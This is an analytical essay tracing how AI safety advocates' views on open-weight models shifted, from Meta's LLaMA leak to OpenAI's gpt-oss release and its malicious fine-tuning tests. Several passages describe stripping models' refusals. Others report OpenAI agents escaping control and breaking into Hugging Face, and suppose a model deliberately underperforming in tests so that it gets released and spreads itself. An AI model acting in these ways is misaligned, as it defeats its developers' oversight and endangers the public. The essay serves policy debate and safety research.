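# How AI safety advocates' stance on open-weight models shifted from 2023 to 2025

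## Why did Meta's Llama models alarm safety advocates in 2023?

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers it learned during training. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, became the best-known publisher of such models in 2023 with its Llama series. Many safety advocates (researchers, writers and campaigners whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI) considered the releases a dangerous mistake that nobody could undo, and some protested outside Meta's San Francisco office. Within two years, several prominent AI safety writers were arguing against campaigning on the issue, and some gave qualified support to an open-weight release from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Others stayed opposed. People who accept a release may think it is harmless, harmful but outweighed by its benefits, or harmful but a poor target for a campaign, and participants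 in the debate have often confused these positions.

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that continue a piece of text by predicting what comes next. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions become good. The finished weights fit on a portable drive, but producing them is expensive. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the computing cost for the Llama 2 models at around $6 million. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own hardware without paying that cost.

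With a closed model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, the weights stay on the developer's machines and users send requests over the internet. The developer can filter those requests, keep records, cut off a customer and fix a fault for everyone at once. CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, calls a model open if its weights are available, whatever else the developer publishes. "Open source" is a stricter term. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) noted that Llama 2's licence excluded commercial users with more than 700 million monthly users and prohibited using the model's output to train other language models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, called Meta's use of the label misleading.

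Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023), a post from a Washington think tank, gives the example of a team that fine-tunes Llama on facts about colleges to make a chatbot for prospective students. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. These refusals are added to what the model has already learned, and further training can remove them.

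### From a research release to a street protest

Meta announced the first LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters (essentially, weights). The licence allowed only noncommercial research, and Meta would approve applicants case by case. Meta said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it wanted to let researchers without large computing budgets study why such models produce bias, toxic comments and falsehoods.

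The restriction lasted about a week. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the strongest language model publicly available at the time, matching or beating much larger systems such as OpenAI's GPT-3 on benchmark tests. A Meta spokesperson defended the release strategy as a balance of responsibility and openness. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I.* that the company did not give up open research.

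Early critics worried about different things. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, quoted in The Verge, expected a wave of personalised spam and phishing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the closed-model developer Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that because the capabilities of these models were largely unknown, each additional model in circulation increased the chance that someone would discover a truly dangerous one. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst possible position, because its model was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it.

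On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the U.S. Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the LLaMA leak. They objected mostly to Meta's process, saying that the company should have foreseen the leak and appeared to have made no meaningful risk assessment. As an example of the risk, they said that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone's son begs for money, while LLaMA wrote it. They also acknowledged that open models have benefits, including helping outsiders find and fix faults and keeping a few companies from dominating the field. They asked, among other things, whether Meta had any policy for deciding that a model was too capable to publish. Experts quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* saw the letter as a threat to open-source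 AI in general.

Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 free of charge for research and commercial use, this time without vetting applicants. *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) reported Meta's argument that openness would improve safety because thousands of outside developers would stress-test the model and the community would fix the problems they found. Before the release, Meta had also had outside testers attack the model and had drawn up an acceptable-use policy forbidding crime and warfare. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had taken the opposite view in March, saying that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise."

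After the release of Llama 2, critics were objecting to Meta's policy of releasing model weights, which the company said it would continue with later models. Their earlier objection was to the leak of the first LLaMA model's weights, an accident that a company can respond to by promising better security.

Holly Elmore, an activist who favoured a pause in AI development, used the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with safety advocates, to announce a demonstration against Meta. In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (2023), she called on Meta to stop publishing weights before its models grew more dangerous. Her press statement, reproduced in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), compared AI with pharmaceuticals and aircraft, which regulators require to be safe before sale. She singled out Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist,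 for saying that he was not worried about bad actors getting powerful AI. One banner at the protest on 29 September read "Don't open source doomsday", according to DailyAI.

### The argument from permanence

Behind the slogans was an argument with several steps, and its opponents accepted most of them.

Seger and colleagues point out that releasing a model's weights has no "undo" function. Meta could take down its own download page, but copies would keep circulating. A developer who finds a flaw in an open model can publish a better version but can't make anyone switch to it, and people who want the flaw have good reason to keep the old one.

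Releasing a model's weights also lets users remove its safeguards. In 2023 several groups of researchers removed Llama 2's refusals for a tiny fraction of what the model had cost to train. Meta had also published a base version without safety fine-tuning, as the press statement in insideHPC pointed out. A developer's pre-release safety tests therefore cover only the model as released, which may behave quite differently from the version someone later misuses.

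Safety advocates also worried about monitoring. A company that serves a closed model can see what users ask for and suspend their accounts. Meta cannot see what people do with Llama on their own machines. CSET observed that oversight then depends on users being open about what they do, including malicious users.

Safety advocates were not the only ones who made these points. Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 that included open-source developers and Meta's Joelle Pineau, listed the inability to withdraw a model and the inability to monitor its use among the defining properties of open models. The dispute was over what these properties implied.

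The protesters concluded that a norm against publishing model weights had to be in place before any model was dangerous enough to need it. Developers often learn what a model can do only after deploying it. If a company publishes everything, it could release the first truly dangerous model and be unable to take it back. By then, its customers, researchers and public reputation would also depend on further releases. Someone who accepted this argument could consider Llama 2 harmless, or even beneficial, and still want Meta to announce the point at which it would stop publishing weights.

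The protest announcement opened by calling Meta's current models "fundamentally unsafe". A commenter who shared the concern about catastrophe objected that existing models were nowhere near the level of danger that safety advocates worried about, and advised Elmore to protest against Meta's policy rather than its past releases. He expected the Llama releases so far to turn out clearly beneficial. He also worried that if the movement warned of danger over Llama 2 and nothing happened, its proposals in five or ten years would be less credible. Elmore answered that the models were already unsafe for the uses people could put them to, and that future releases would be worse. Other commenters doubted that the public would notice the distinction between Meta's policy and its past releases. Elmore did concede another point and removed the announcement's accusation that Meta was not truly open source,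 which was at odds with the demand that Meta be less open.

The commenter was more accurate on the facts than his opponent, and Seger and colleagues agreed with him in the most careful safety paper of that autumn. Most of them worked at or close to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute then based in Oxford. They stated in a footnote that they did not claim existing models were too risky to publish, and they accepted that open-sourcing had brought large net benefits so far. They were concerned about "highly capable" models likely to appear soon, which might help non-experts obtain biological weapons or give attackers new ways to strike critical infrastructure.

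Safety advocates also argued that the good record of open-source software might not carry over to language models. When programmers find a hole in open software, they can usually write a fix quickly and distribute it easily, so openness helps defenders more than attackers. Faults in a language model are slow to investigate and hard to repair, and the repair may never reach the many products that others have built on the model. Open release also lets attackers strip a model's safeguards and train it in new skills.

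Their recommendations ran as follows:

- Developers and governments should accept that some models will be too risky to open-source, at least at first.
- Developers should assess the risks rigorously before release, and should give their testers the chance to fine-tune the model, since malicious users will do so.
- They should consider alternatives, such as releasing a model in stages or giving researchers and auditors supervised access.
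- Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should work out together which components are safe to publish in which combinations.
- Governments should oversee open models and, where the stakes are high enough, enforce safety measures through liability law, licensing or fines.

The paper said "at least at first" because society might build defences against a given capability, after which developers could safely release the same weights.

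Supporters of openness replied within weeks. On 31 October 2023, the day after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, Mozilla published a joint statement with dozens of signatories from the field. New America quoted its central charge, that belief in tight proprietary control as the only protection from large-scale harm was "naive at best, dangerous at worst." The signatories wanted many people to be able to examine the models, and power over them to be spread more widely. Their argument has some force against the banner at Meta's office, but it does not fully answer Seger and colleagues, who accepted the value of outside scrutiny and argued that for a small class of models there were less risky ways to get it. Scrutiny also helps little once a malicious user has a model, because finding a fault does not remove it from that user's copy.

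### The pandemic study and the missing comparison

The study that drew the most attention came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the biosecurity group SecureBio. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) gathered 17 people from the Boston area. Some had no biology training and others were graduate students in biology, though none in virology. The participants played bioterrorists seeking a historical pandemic virus. The researchers chose one to which most people now have some immunity, to keep the exercise low-risk. Each participant questioned two versions of Llama 2, Meta's own and one with its refusals removed, and could also search the web.

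The researchers told participants to be openly malicious so that Llama 2 would imitate a future model with safeguards good enough to refuse anything dangerous. A cunning user could get round Llama 2's own safeguards, but the researchers reasoned that even Llama 2 would detect openly malicious questions. Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instruction closely. Meta's version nearly always refused these eleven, and the altered version nearly always tried to help them.

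After one to three hours, no participant had enough information to obtain the virus, though the researchers judged that one came very close. False citations and other errors from the models wasted a lot of the participants' time. When participants missed an item on the researchers' private checklist, the researchers questioned the altered model and found that it could supply the item if asked correctly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who already knows the answer can tell a correct response from an invented one.

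The larger gap is that the study had no comparison group using only the web. It shows convincingly that removing refusals changes what a model will say, but it cannot show whether someone with the altered model gets further than someone with a search engine, which is what policymakers need to know. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argued that a patient tutor makes hard material easier to grasp and a plan look more feasible, and that this ease affects behaviour, but they did not claim that Llama supplied otherwise unobtainable facts. Their argument is plausible, and a comparison group would have tested it. They conceded that the openness of current models arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but forecast that the openness of future models would. They proposed making any developer who publishes weights or fails to keep them secure liable for catastrophic damage,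 with compulsory insurance.

Kapoor and colleagues turned the objection into a method. They argued that analysts should assess a release's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what closed models, search engines and other existing tools already make possible. The analyst first identifies the threat and the likely attacker, then establishes how much of that harm already occurs and what defences exist. The analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the harm only after these steps, then asks how easily new defences could counter the added harm, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

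They assessed seven published studies of misuse against these six steps and judged six of the studies incomplete. The pandemic study had named its threat clearly and discussed some existing defences, but they found that it had not addressed the other four steps. They also cited two newer studies, one by Mouton and colleagues at the research institute RAND and one by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, in which access to a language model gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Information might not be the main obstacle to such an attack.

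The framework gave mixed results for open models. It indicated a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. The marginal risk was considerable for sexual images made of real people without their consent, which had real victims and no foreseeable good defence.

The paper's analysis had limits that mattered a great deal to safety advocates. The paper acknowledges that it gives no way to weigh risks against benefits or to assess dangers nobody has thought of, and those unforeseen dangers were what worried Jack Clark about the leak. It also excludes scenarios in which AI systems themselves take over, the fear that motivated many of the protesters. The choice of baseline can also affect the result, because if each new open model is compared with the last one, every increase in risk may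 look small while the total keeps growing.

Even so, after 2024 it became hard to argue seriously about a release without naming a baseline. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools, and a comparison on release day cannot show how much harm later fine-tuning will make possible.

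### 2024: a federal report and a California bill

Biden's executive order had given the Commerce Department 270 days to report on models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the findings on 30 July 2024. It considered the marginal risk of open weights and concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting them at that time, though it did not rule out later restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence on what open models can do, evaluate it against agreed indicators, and be ready to act if the risks grew. This was close to what the careful safety papers had said about existing models. The NTIA's approach left open who would notice in time that a future model was different, and an agency cannot take weights back after their release.

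California's legislature was meanwhile working on SB 1047, a bill that did try to act beforehand. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. In its final form, it applied to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on infrastructure.

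Opponents, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the computer scientist Andrew Ng, said the bill would ban open-source AI or make it impossible in practice. They argued that a developer could not shut down a model that thousands of strangers had downloaded, or answer for what they did with it.

Defenders, including the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander, replied that nothing in the bill forbade publishing weights. After the bill was amended, the duty to shut down models covered only copies the developer controlled. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning another company's model would take over responsibility for the result. Meta's largest open model that summer, Llama 3.1, had used less than half the computing needed to reach the bill's threshold. The bill also included a marginal-risk test, which excluded harm from information that an ordinary person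 could reasonably get elsewhere.

The defenders were right that the text contained no ban. A stronger objection was that the duty of reasonable care extended to altered versions of a model. A developer who knows that anyone can remove a model's refusals can hardly count them as a precaution, so publishing the weights of a model capable of helping to cause mass casualties might well have been unlawful in practice. Kapoor and colleagues had warned in February 2024 that open developers would find duties over downstream use very hard, perhaps impossible, to meet. People persuaded by Seger and colleagues would have wanted a law to stop such a release.

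The legislature passed the bill in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, exactly a year after the protest at Meta's office. His stated reason, which had little to do with open weights, was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

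## Why did some safety writers argue against campaigning on open weights?

In spring 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. It was mainly worried about biological weapons. Opus 4 is closed, so Anthropic could put safeguards around it. But other companies, some of which publish their weights, seemed likely to reach the same level soon, if they had not already. By the 2023 protesters' reasoning, this was the time to campaign hard.

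In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, advised against campaigning on open weights. He expected that releasing open models at the capability level he was discussing would cause a great many deaths, but thought it would probably still do more good than harm. He thought people worried about AI takeover should put their effort elsewhere.

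### Counting the deaths

Greenblatt estimated that open models able to help amateurs substantially with bioweapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world where nobody publishes such models and closed models have good safeguards. This figure is an average over possible outcomes. In most years nobody would die, but very rarely millions would.

Greenblatt didn't show how he reached 100,000 deaths a year, so the figure is best taken as a rough order of magnitude. He said that COVID-19 killed around 30 million people and that open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An extra 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths comes to 30,000 deaths a year on average. Getting to 100,000 requires either an extra chance of about 0.33%, which is a generous reading of "somewhat more", or a typical pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19.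 Greenblatt may have had the second in mind, since he stressed that rare extreme events account for much of the total and that one well-publicised attack might inspire imitators.

Readers questioned whether Greenblatt's estimates were too high or too low. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, used data from 1900 to 2023 to calculate that epidemics and pandemics would kill an average of 2.36 million people a year at today's population. Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year would add about 4%. Grilo had little idea whether that was too high or too low, and asked if anyone had modelled it. Greenblatt replied that formal models based on expert surveys existed but were not yet public. Under the LessWrong copy of *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, one commenter thought 0.1% was too low. Another said that terrorists already have cheap ways to do enormous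 damage and almost never use them. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but said his probabilities were low enough that a handful of slightly competent attempts would justify them.

Greenblatt then valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the damage from the deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% beyond what the same model would add as a closed product, and he doubted it would. He therefore considered such a release harmful on ordinary cost-benefit grounds, though the rest of his case depends on a much larger danger.

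### Weighing them against AI takeover

Greenblatt put the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity. He thought open weights reduce that danger by letting safety researchers outside the big companies fine-tune a model however they like, study versions that don't refuse requests and examine the model's internal workings. He also thought open models help by showing the public and politicians what AI can do.

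Twenty percent of the world's population is more than 1.6 billion people. If open weights cut that expected toll by one part in 16,000, they would offset a year of the bioweapon deaths. This is why someone with Greenblatt's expectations can accept a number of deaths that most people would find monstrous. His conclusion is fragile, though, because raising the expected toll by the same fraction would double the harm. He said open weights could raise it by helping outside researchers make AI more capable in general, which he considered probably bad. He also speculated that open models might slow progress by cutting into the largest companies' profits. His whole argument depends on his judgement that the balance was favourable. He did not try to demonstrate this, saying that it depended on tricky questions about the value of extra safety research and public awareness.

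The argument also depends on pessimism about how governments and companies will handle later risks. Greenblatt wrote that if he expected them to do reasonably well, accepting this tradeoff probably wouldn't make sense. Open weights would also be much less valuable if safety researchers had better access to closed models.

He would not advocate for such releases, which he described as paying "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and he called it aggressive for a company to make one on its own authority. But he also thought it a mistake for people focused on takeover to campaign against them, because they would be opposing something that probably helped their cause and starting a conflict with a popular movement. He counted op-eds, lobbying, organising employees and social media drives as campaigning, but not simply saying that a release was bad.

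Greenblatt thought safety advocates could instead criticize companies for breaking their own safety policies, weakening those policies without a public justification, or testing their models badly. They could also press developers to remove virology data from training, which he guessed might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, even though a determined terrorist could train the knowledge back in. And they could push companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen orders and check their customers. He thought this screening could eliminate most of the danger from models at this level, though not from models that help with advanced weapons research.

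### Did researchers need the largest models?

One LessWrong commenter questioned how much open weights for large models help safety research. He said safety researchers had barely used the weights of V3 and R1, the large models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and worked with much smaller models of 8 or 32 billion parameters. He argued that small models will become useful to bioterrorists later than large ones, and that developers can remove biology from a small model's training data without driving customers away. Someone replied that people did use a 70-billion-parameter Llama and would move to bigger models in time.

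This is a serious problem for Greenblatt's argument. If small models supply most of the research benefit, the world could get that benefit without anyone publishing the weights of a model that helps amateurs make bioweapons. The remaining reason to release large models would be to raise public awareness, and nobody has measured how much open weights do that.

Another commenter worried that open weights would help actors such as North Korea, which probably can't build a frontier model (one at the leading edge of ability) from scratch but might manage to fine-tune one on a large scale for weapons work and other purposes. A third feared that a dangerous model would deliberately underperform in its developer's tests so that the developer would publish it and it could then spread copies of itself. He thought some people should call such releases a terrible idea in advance, so that they would have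 credibility after things went wrong. Greenblatt's rule allows this, since he did not object to people predicting disaster or calling a release unacceptable.

Greenblatt rejected the argument, made at the 2023 protest, for campaigning early to set a precedent. He thought this would mean a large fight for a doubtful and fairly small gain, over a demand that its own advocates only half believed in. He guessed that big companies and governments would probably stop wanting to publish weights once models became much more dangerous. He acknowledged that a company might underestimate its model, or might release a powerful one for commercial reasons. Earlier critics had feared these exceptions, and one would be enough to cause the harm they feared, because nobody can take back published weights.

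### When would the answer change?

Greenblatt expected open release to become harmful overall at higher levels of ability. The harmful releases would include models that can copy themselves and keep running without human help, and models that significantly speed up AI research. He put that speedup at perhaps 1.5 times faster algorithmic progress, which means improving the methods that get more ability out of the same computing power. He was less certain about models that accelerate the development of new bioweapons, but thought releasing them would probably be bad too. He also objected to any release that gave away important training methods competitors didn't already have. Even at these levels of ability, he was unsure that campaigning would be worthwhile.

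By late 2026 closed models seemed to be near the first of these levels. The evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

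These figures are not directly comparable to Greenblatt's 1.5, because METR measured the overall pace at which Anthropic's models improve, while his threshold concerns only algorithmic progress. METR was also studying a company with vast computing power and closed models, some of them unreleased, whereas Greenblatt asked what would happen if anyone could download a model that good.

Greenblatt himself had expected slower progress. He had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI). Earlier in 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt had considered a claim that Anthropic's Mythos model made the company's staff four times more productive. He took this to mean that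 the AI was worth as much as having every employee do four hours' work in one, and thought it very unlikely.

How soon open models might reach Greenblatt's threshold depends on how far they trail closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind in hacking ability (reported in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at a little over four months, measured by the length of task a model can complete. If the same lag held for AI research, open models could reach the threshold in 2027. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) gave reasons to expect a longer wait, arguing that the models companies use internally are far ahead of any open one at AI research, that this gap is probably widening, and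 that smaller labs lack the computing power to exploit such a model anyway. He discloses that he works for a company that serves open models.

### Scott Alexander's case for waiting

Greenblatt's argument depended on open releases being beneficial on balance. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) gave similar advice without assuming this. The month before, more than a hundred companies had signed a letter supporting open weights, and some supporters of open weights suspected safety advocates of running the opposition. Alexander replied that most safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral" and that he knew of none that made the issue central to its activism. A few had proposed policies that happened to be incompatible with open weights.

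He was neutral too, although he doubted that open weights would last. On the risk of AI takeover, he argued first that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so hobbyists with open models aren't undermining a solution that the big companies already have. If the companies did find one, their models would be about six months ahead of the open ones, and they could use that time to warn people and prepare. The estimates from the UK institute and Mozilla suggest that six months is towards the high end.

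Misuse by humans worried him more, and his argument about it was political. He wrote that governments hate to prepare for disasters and overreact after they happen, so safety advocates should demand action in advance only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. An AI takeover meets that condition, he argued, because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. He thought hacking did not meet it, because criminals with open models would do billions of dollars' worth of damage, everyone would panic, and the government would ban open weights long before the internet collapsed.

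Alexander applied the same reasoning to bioterrorism. The median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups and individuals is zero, and the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale up well. He argued that AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so that someone's anthrax letters will kill two people instead of one. He expected such an attack to be enough to get open weights banned, and thought that campaigning before then would use up all the movement's political capital and fail anyway. He wanted safety advocates to publish an honest prediction, take no action on it, and save their influence for dangers that give no warning. They could still support good policies that incidentally hurt open weights, as long as they admitted the damage.

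He also saw merit in the argument for open weights. They are the only way for people to own an AI without depending on a company's terms, and he felt their defenders deserved a chance to show that disaster was avoidable.

The strongest counterargument, in Alexander's own view, is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that there may be no attack in the short time between models that double an attacker's effectiveness and models that multiply it a thousandfold. He acknowledged this risk but thought it more likely that AI would make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would get people's attention.

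The counterargument deserves more weight than he gave it. A median of zero describes the typical bioterrorist, but nearly all of Greenblatt's expected deaths come from exceptional ones. A ban after the first small disaster would also stop only later releases. The model used in the attack would stay in circulation, along with any stronger ones published before the government acted. If AI development is now going twice as fast, more of those stronger models could be released before a ban.

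### The writers and groups that stayed opposed

Zvi Mowshowitz, who like Alexander had defended California's SB 1047 in 2024, did not become neutral on open weights. In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), an issue of his newsletter from the same summer, he wrote that open frontier models are unsafe and "nothing can fix this", because anyone can remove their restrictions. But he conceded that the level of ability at which they become dangerous "has proven higher than I expected", and accepted that someone could take AI seriously and still support open weights up to some threshold.

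Mowshowitz shared part of Alexander's forecast. He expected that, unless the danger arrived too suddenly, human misuse would cause smaller disasters before any loss of control, giving people a chance to react. But he doubted that they would react in earnest until something catastrophic happened or people got seriously hurt. Alexander cited the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, as one example of the public ignoring threats until they materialise and then responding. Mowshowitz saw the response to the break-in as further evidence of how much it would take to make people act. The incident is a poor test of either man's view, since the agents belonged to a developer of closed models.

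He also argued that not releasing the model would have left everyone freer, because if the world waits too long, humans will either lose control or keep it through mass surveillance or worse. For safety research, he favoured letting outsiders examine a model's internals without publishing its weights. That would provide much of what Greenblatt valued in open weights, though it would risk another leak like that of the first LLaMA. Mowshowitz expected open models to match the hacking ability of Mythos within a year. He predicted that the world would patch some software in time and suffer some damage where it had not.

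The organisations calling for AI development to stop have had priorities other than open weights. PauseAI, which started in 2023, set out its strategy in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*. It wants to build a body of voters who care about extinction, because politicians say they cannot act without public support. One member of the European Parliament told the group that she agreed with it but could not act alone. PauseAI's central demand is a pause on building stronger models, which would cover both open and closed ones, so it does not need a separate campaign on weights.

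Much the same is true of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work. Their 2025 book argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone, no matter who built it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed the year since the book's publication. They focused on the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos and on the agents that had escaped from OpenAI's control, both cases of danger from closed developers. If building the system is the fatal step, it matters much less whether the developer then publishes the weights. danielms concluded that governments must stop frontier development and need not ban open weights to do so.

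### Who actually changed their mind?

Alexander explained why he had changed his mind. In a footnote, he recalled that he and several others had objected to OpenAI's original plan, in 2016, to be open. They had assumed that advanced AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone with a copy to become a leading developer. Instead, it turned out to need enormous computing power, and people who download a model today can use it but, in his view, can't improve on it. That reason would weaken if open models became good enough to speed up AI research, which is the threshold Greenblatt set. Mowshowitz revised his estimate of when the danger starts but kept his conclusion.

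Greenblatt, by contrast, does not describe changing his mind in his post, which he published partly to put his views on record. Others had expressed similar views earlier. In a discussion from 2024 or before, under the question *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad*, one LessWrong commenter complained that he kept encountering the belief that safety people greatly feared the direct effects of publishing current models. He said he heard this from people who didn't understand the field's concerns, and not particularly from those who did. That is one person's impression, and the protest outside Meta's office shows that it was not true of everyone. But it fits the careful papers of 2023, which had not called existing models too risky to publish.

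Some writers who advised against a campaign, or against regulation, still thought open models were dangerous. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"* belongs to a series of posts written to draw attention to those dangers, yet it opposes regulating open models today. In a talk titled *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the safety researcher Stephen Casper called such models inevitable. He said they were already contributing to harm, because people who make sexual images of children prefer open models, which run offline where no company can detect the crime. He concluded that anyone serious about AI safety has to work on making open models less dangerous.

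## How was gpt-oss tested, and what did safety writers make of its release?

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, the first it had released openly since GPT-2 in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters, runs on a single high-end graphics processor and nearly matches o4-mini, a closed model OpenAI was then selling. The smaller gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion parameters, needs only 16 gigabytes of memory and performs about as well as the older o3-mini. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the models with almost no conditions.

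OpenAI changed its approach to open models under pressure. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering and performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model of that kind. Stephen Casper recalled in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that a month earlier, talk of frontier AI had usually meant a few closed models, with Meta's Llama 3 perhaps a distant fourth. He first thought DeepSeek's success would be short-lived, but strong open models kept arriving every few weeks. At the end of January Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Reddit users he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In July the Trump administration called for leading open models built on American values in its AI Action Plan. OpenAI similarly said at the launch that open models made in the US would help expand "democratic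 AI rails".

Altman had postponed the launch in July to allow more safety tests. He pointed out that nobody can take back published weights, the same point the protesters outside Meta's office had made.

### Training the model to do harm

Developers of open models had usually reported only how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who is technically skilled, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

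The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. It remained about as capable as before. They then trained one version further in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in hacking. They left out the third danger OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because they judged the model far from dangerous in that area.

The researchers tested whether the altered model reached the "High" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in making known biological threats. The researchers mainly compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High. To assess marginal risk, they also tested whether gpt-oss went well beyond existing open models, comparing it with an updated DeepSeek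 R1 and two other Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

Three of the biology tests gave these scores, in per cent:

| | Questions on making a biological threat | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before alteration | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b after malicious fine-tuning | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3 without refusals | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
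| Kimi K2 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human experts | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The zero in the first column came from refusals. Once the refusals were gone, gpt-oss far outscored the experts, but so did every other model. The other two tests involve identifying what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. ProtocolQA uses published procedures, while TroubleshootingBench uses procedures from experts' own lab work that are not online. On both tests, every model did worse than the experts, and the extra training improved gpt-oss by less than three points.

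The hacking results were less worrying. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported that the altered model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles. Neither model could break into any of five simulated computer networks unaided. Wallace and colleagues mostly blamed general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools.

OpenAI concluded that the altered model was below High in both fields and that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The second conclusion depends on the test used. On TroubleshootingBench, the altered model scored about 40% higher than the best open rival. Part of that lead arose because the researchers had not fine-tuned the rivals or given them a browser. But gpt-oss was also ahead before it was altered, and Wallace and colleagues report both leads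 as statistically significant. They accepted that the release might add a small amount of biological capability.

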